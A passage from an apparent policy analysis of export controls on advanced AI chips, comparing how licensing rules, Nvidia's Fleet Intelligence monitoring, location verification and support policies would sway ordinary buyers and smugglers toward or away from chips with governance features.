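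The reply was sound under the rules of early 2025, but those rules have changed. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several of its licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes only the manufacturing exception as surviving, so the LPP exception has presumably gone. The new rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, so an allowance of 1,700 certified chips for a Malaysian company would now loosen the controls.

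Commerce could still apply Burga's principle by keeping the licence requirement for all chips but deciding applications for certified chips first. It is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The new rule already grants a privilege, but it depends on the buyer rather than the chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies headquartered in the United States, or owned by one that is, need no licence for chips sent to those five countries if the required reports are filed. An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore gains nothing under this rule by choosing a governed chip, and its Malaysian competitor needs a licence whichever chip it chooses.

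Certification also gives makers a reason to want a weak standard, because they would run or fund the tests and profit from passing them. Revoking a certificate would stop only future sales. Under Burga's original figures, a buyer who had used the full allowance for a year before the revocation would have 1,500 more chips than an uncertified buyer could have imported, worth about $37.5 million.

### Features that buyers want anyway

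A governance feature is easier to accept if it comes with something useful. The most developed example is Fleet Intelligence, an optional service that Nvidia announced in December 2025. A small program that the owner installs on each server sends readings on temperature, power use, errors and workload to Nvidia's service. A dashboard shows the state of every chip and warns of parts that may be about to fail.

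Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free in 2026 and published the code of its program, which can read a server's settings but not change them. On Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin, the service also uses attestation to check daily that the firmware is genuine. According to Martin, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by the end of November.

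If the warnings kept a chip in paid use for 2% more of the year, or about a week, the owner would earn roughly $500 more a year at the H100's rent, or $1,500 over three years. That would be enough to keep the ordinary buyers in the example on governed chips, but only if ungoverned chips lacked the same benefit. Fleet Intelligence also works on the older H100, though without attestation, and TechSpot notes that owners can still use an older Nvidia tool to diagnose faults locally. For now, monitoring gives buyers little reason to prefer a chip with a governance feature.

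Confidential computing is a better candidate. It keeps data encrypted while the chip is working on it, so a bank renting a server, for example, doesn't have to trust the operator with its data. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that Nvidia's optional location check uses the same functions. Both need a protected key and a way to prove what firmware is running, so a buyer who wants confidential computing has already paid for much of the hardware that a location check requires.

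Owners of expensive servers also want protection against theft. A location report that nobody can forge would help honest owners find stolen servers and regulators find smuggled ones. Owners would want to control an anti-theft lock, but a lock against smuggling has to work even when the owner is the smuggler.

The added benefit also has to be real, and few companies ever found a use for the Pentium III serial number.

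Evaders gain almost nothing from a feature that requires them to enrol. TechSpot judged Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence unlikely to do much against smuggling while it remained optional. Owners also enrol each server separately, so they could register the machines that stay in Malaysia and leave out those bound for China. The dashboard doesn't prove where a machine is either, because the "compute zones" that group machines by location are labels the owner assigns, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. Nvidia would need the separate location check to catch a false label.

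### Designs that cost ordinary buyers less

The $3,000 of distrust in the example could have several causes, such as fear of spying, remote shutdown or stricter rules later. Designers can reduce some of these fears.

One way to make governed chips more attractive is to collect less data. Burga says a timed location check can place a chip to within tens to hundreds of miles and transmits nothing about its work. Fleet Intelligence collects much more and keeps it for 365 days by default, though owners can change that period. Records of power use and workload could reveal when a company is training a large model. A cloud company might accept a location check but refuse to send such records to its supplier, so a legal requirement limited to location would be easier to accept than one that included all of Fleet Intelligence.

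Ruling out remote shutdown would also reassure buyers, but it would help evaders. If a chip only reports its location, a smuggler can disconnect it and keep using it. Burga argues that the missing reports would still alert the authorities, who could then investigate the company that bought the chip. An investigation threatens a cloud company with a reputation and staff in Singapore much more than a shell company that its owners can abandon.

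Open specifications and outside audits address the problem Nvidia had in the H20 dispute, when it could deny that the chip had a hidden function but could not quickly prove there was none. Publishing the Fleet Intelligence program lets customers see what it sends, but not the firmware underneath, where a hidden function would more likely be. Nvidia also runs the service that checks whether a chip's firmware is genuine, using its own reference values. An independent laboratory with access to the designs could give foreign customers more confidence, but this would expose trade secrets to more people.

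Huizenga's draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), is a partial solution. It provides for input from specialists in firmware, hardware security and privacy, including academics, before Commerce reports on suitable mechanisms. But consulting experts about a design would not tell customers whether the finished chip matches it.

Even a good design may not convince buyers that the terms will stay the same. Nvidia put "Opt-In" in the title of its December 2025 announcement. In October 2026, when MIT Technology Review asked whether the software could prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly and called the diversion of its products "a drop in the bucket", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). On 30 November it said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting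 out AI chips) outside the United States. Opponents of the Clipper Chip had worried about the same change from voluntary to compulsory.

Who imposes the requirement may also matter. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look government-controlled. ITI (2025), a technology trade association, warned Congress that Chinese makers could advertise their chips as "tracking-free". Nvidia's new requirement could show whether ordinary buyers care, because it applies to neoclouds with no connection to smuggling. But it came less than two weeks after the licence rule for Southeast Asia, so either could explain a fall in sales there.

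### Features in the newest chips only

A maker can also put the feature only in its fastest new chips, so buyers who avoid it must accept slower, less efficient ones. Nvidia already does something similar in Fleet Intelligence, whose attestation checks cover Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not the H100's generation.

The 2007 truck rules made compliant engines the worse purchase, because the old ones were cheaper to buy and run. New AI chips are more efficient than old ones, which gives an ordinary data centre a reason to buy them despite the governance feature.

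This approach is also more likely than the others to reach evaders. If avoiding the feature meant losing $10,000 of computing value instead of $2,000, half of the evaders in the example would choose governed chips. In late 2026, Chinese buyers were willing to pay around $3 million for a B300 server even though older chips were on sale, which suggests that many of them badly want the newest hardware.

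Evaders who settle for old chips would lose more if they train large models than if they only run them. In tests by Cao and colleagues, the A100 ran a large language model more cheaply than the H100, so evaders who only want to run models may lose nothing.

The feature also has to do more than report, because a buyer can disconnect a new chip that has a location check, still get its full speed, and so avoid the handicap. According to Bot Mutiny, Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would penalise buyers who disconnect their chips, but ordinary buyers would have more reason to fear it than a location check.

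Limiting the governance feature to new chip generations costs the government almost nothing. It works slowly, though, because chips already sold stay in use without the feature until they wear out or are no longer worth running. Buyers would also know which generation was the last without it, and could stock up if the maker had enough to sell.

### Making ungoverned chips worth less

Companies can withhold warranties, repairs and software updates from chips without governance features. Buyers of smuggled Nvidia systems have little support left to lose, because Nvidia already refuses to service those systems, yet they still pay several times the American price. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through purchases by universities and through companies in Southeast Asia.

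The effect also depends on whether the supply of ungoverned chips can change. In the example with 200 ungoverned chips, suppose every buyer values the missing support at $4,000. The premium falls from $12,000 to $8,000, but the same 200 evaders still buy the chips, and only the sellers lose. If smugglers can instead bring in any number of chips at an extra cost of $8,000 each, the loss of support cuts the number of evaders who buy them from 300 to 200. A crackdown that raised the smugglers' cost by $4,000 would have the same effect. Withholding support does nothing about Huawei's chips, which come with Huawei's own support.

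Withdrawing support from lawfully bought old chips would be a mistake. It would punish ordinary buyers for buying before the rule, and they might reasonably expect the same treatment of their next purchase.

Nvidia also now requires cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This gives companies that want Nvidia's endorsement a strong reason to comply, but a smuggler's front company can manage without that endorsement. The policy would catch a partner that diverts some of its chips only if the partner had enrolled them all.

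Governments could also use public procurement, buying computing only from cloud companies that use governed chips. A company serving both public and private customers might find it simpler to run one kind of chip for everyone. The Clipper Chip is a discouraging precedent, since the government bought 9,000 telephone encryption devices containing it and few private buyers followed. But each device served only its owner and the people the owner called, while a cloud company can rent the same server to many customers.

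Private customers could write the same condition into their cloud contracts. Insurers could charge less to cover servers whose location the owner can prove, and the discount might appeal to an honest owner with hundreds of servers. It would have little effect on evaders, since smuggled servers are already difficult to insure.

The November rule affects what chips abroad can earn. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres that had already passed this limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule applies to governed and ungoverned chips alike, so it gives buyers no reason to prefer governed ones. Commerce could change that by accepting data from governed chips as proof that a data centre is below the limit. A location check would not be enough,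 because it does not show who is renting the chip.

A tax on old chips would have to be far heavier than the floor stocks tax on CFC-12, and it still could not reach holders abroad.

### How the policies compare

The table applies each policy separately to the example at the start of this section. The values for monitoring and support are guesses, so the figures show how the policies differ and do not forecast their effects.

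| Policy | Assumed effect | Ordinary buyers who leave | Evaders who leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | All | 90% | – |
| Licence a month sooner | Worth $2,000 to every buyer | None | 80% | More chips exported if the feature fails |
| Useful monitoring | Worth $1,500 to ordinary buyers only | None | 90% | The maker's development work |
| Less intrusive design | Ordinary buyers' distrust falls to $300 | None | 90% | A weaker feature if it rules out shutdown |
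| Newest chips only | Ungoverned chips worth $10,000 less | None | 50% | Years of ungoverned older chips |
| No support for ungoverned chips | Ungoverned chips worth another $4,000 less | None | 70% | Harm to lawful owners of old chips |

Any one of the policies is enough to keep ordinary buyers on governed chips, because they needed only a little over $1,000 in added benefit. Evaders respond much less, because most of them would lose far more by buying governed chips. A faster licence, a feature limited to the newest chips and the loss of support would together make ungoverned chips $16,000 worse by comparison, but a fifth of evaders would still choose them.

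If the less intrusive design, which rules out remote shutdown, halved what each evader lost from the feature, 80% of evaders would leave governed chips instead of 90%. This would achieve little, since the additional 10% would stay only because the chips no longer hindered them much.

The table also assumes that the supply of ungoverned chips can grow. If the only ungoverned chips are a fixed stock of 2,000 old ones, persuading ordinary buyers to accept the feature makes those chips cheaper for evaders. If ordinary buyers would pay $3,000 to avoid the feature, the premium stays at $3,000 and prices out 15% of the evaders. If they would pay only $300, the premium falls to $300 and nearly every evader can afford an ungoverned chip. A policy that reassures ordinary buyers therefore works better alongside a limit on resales of old chips, such as the one in Huizenga's draft.
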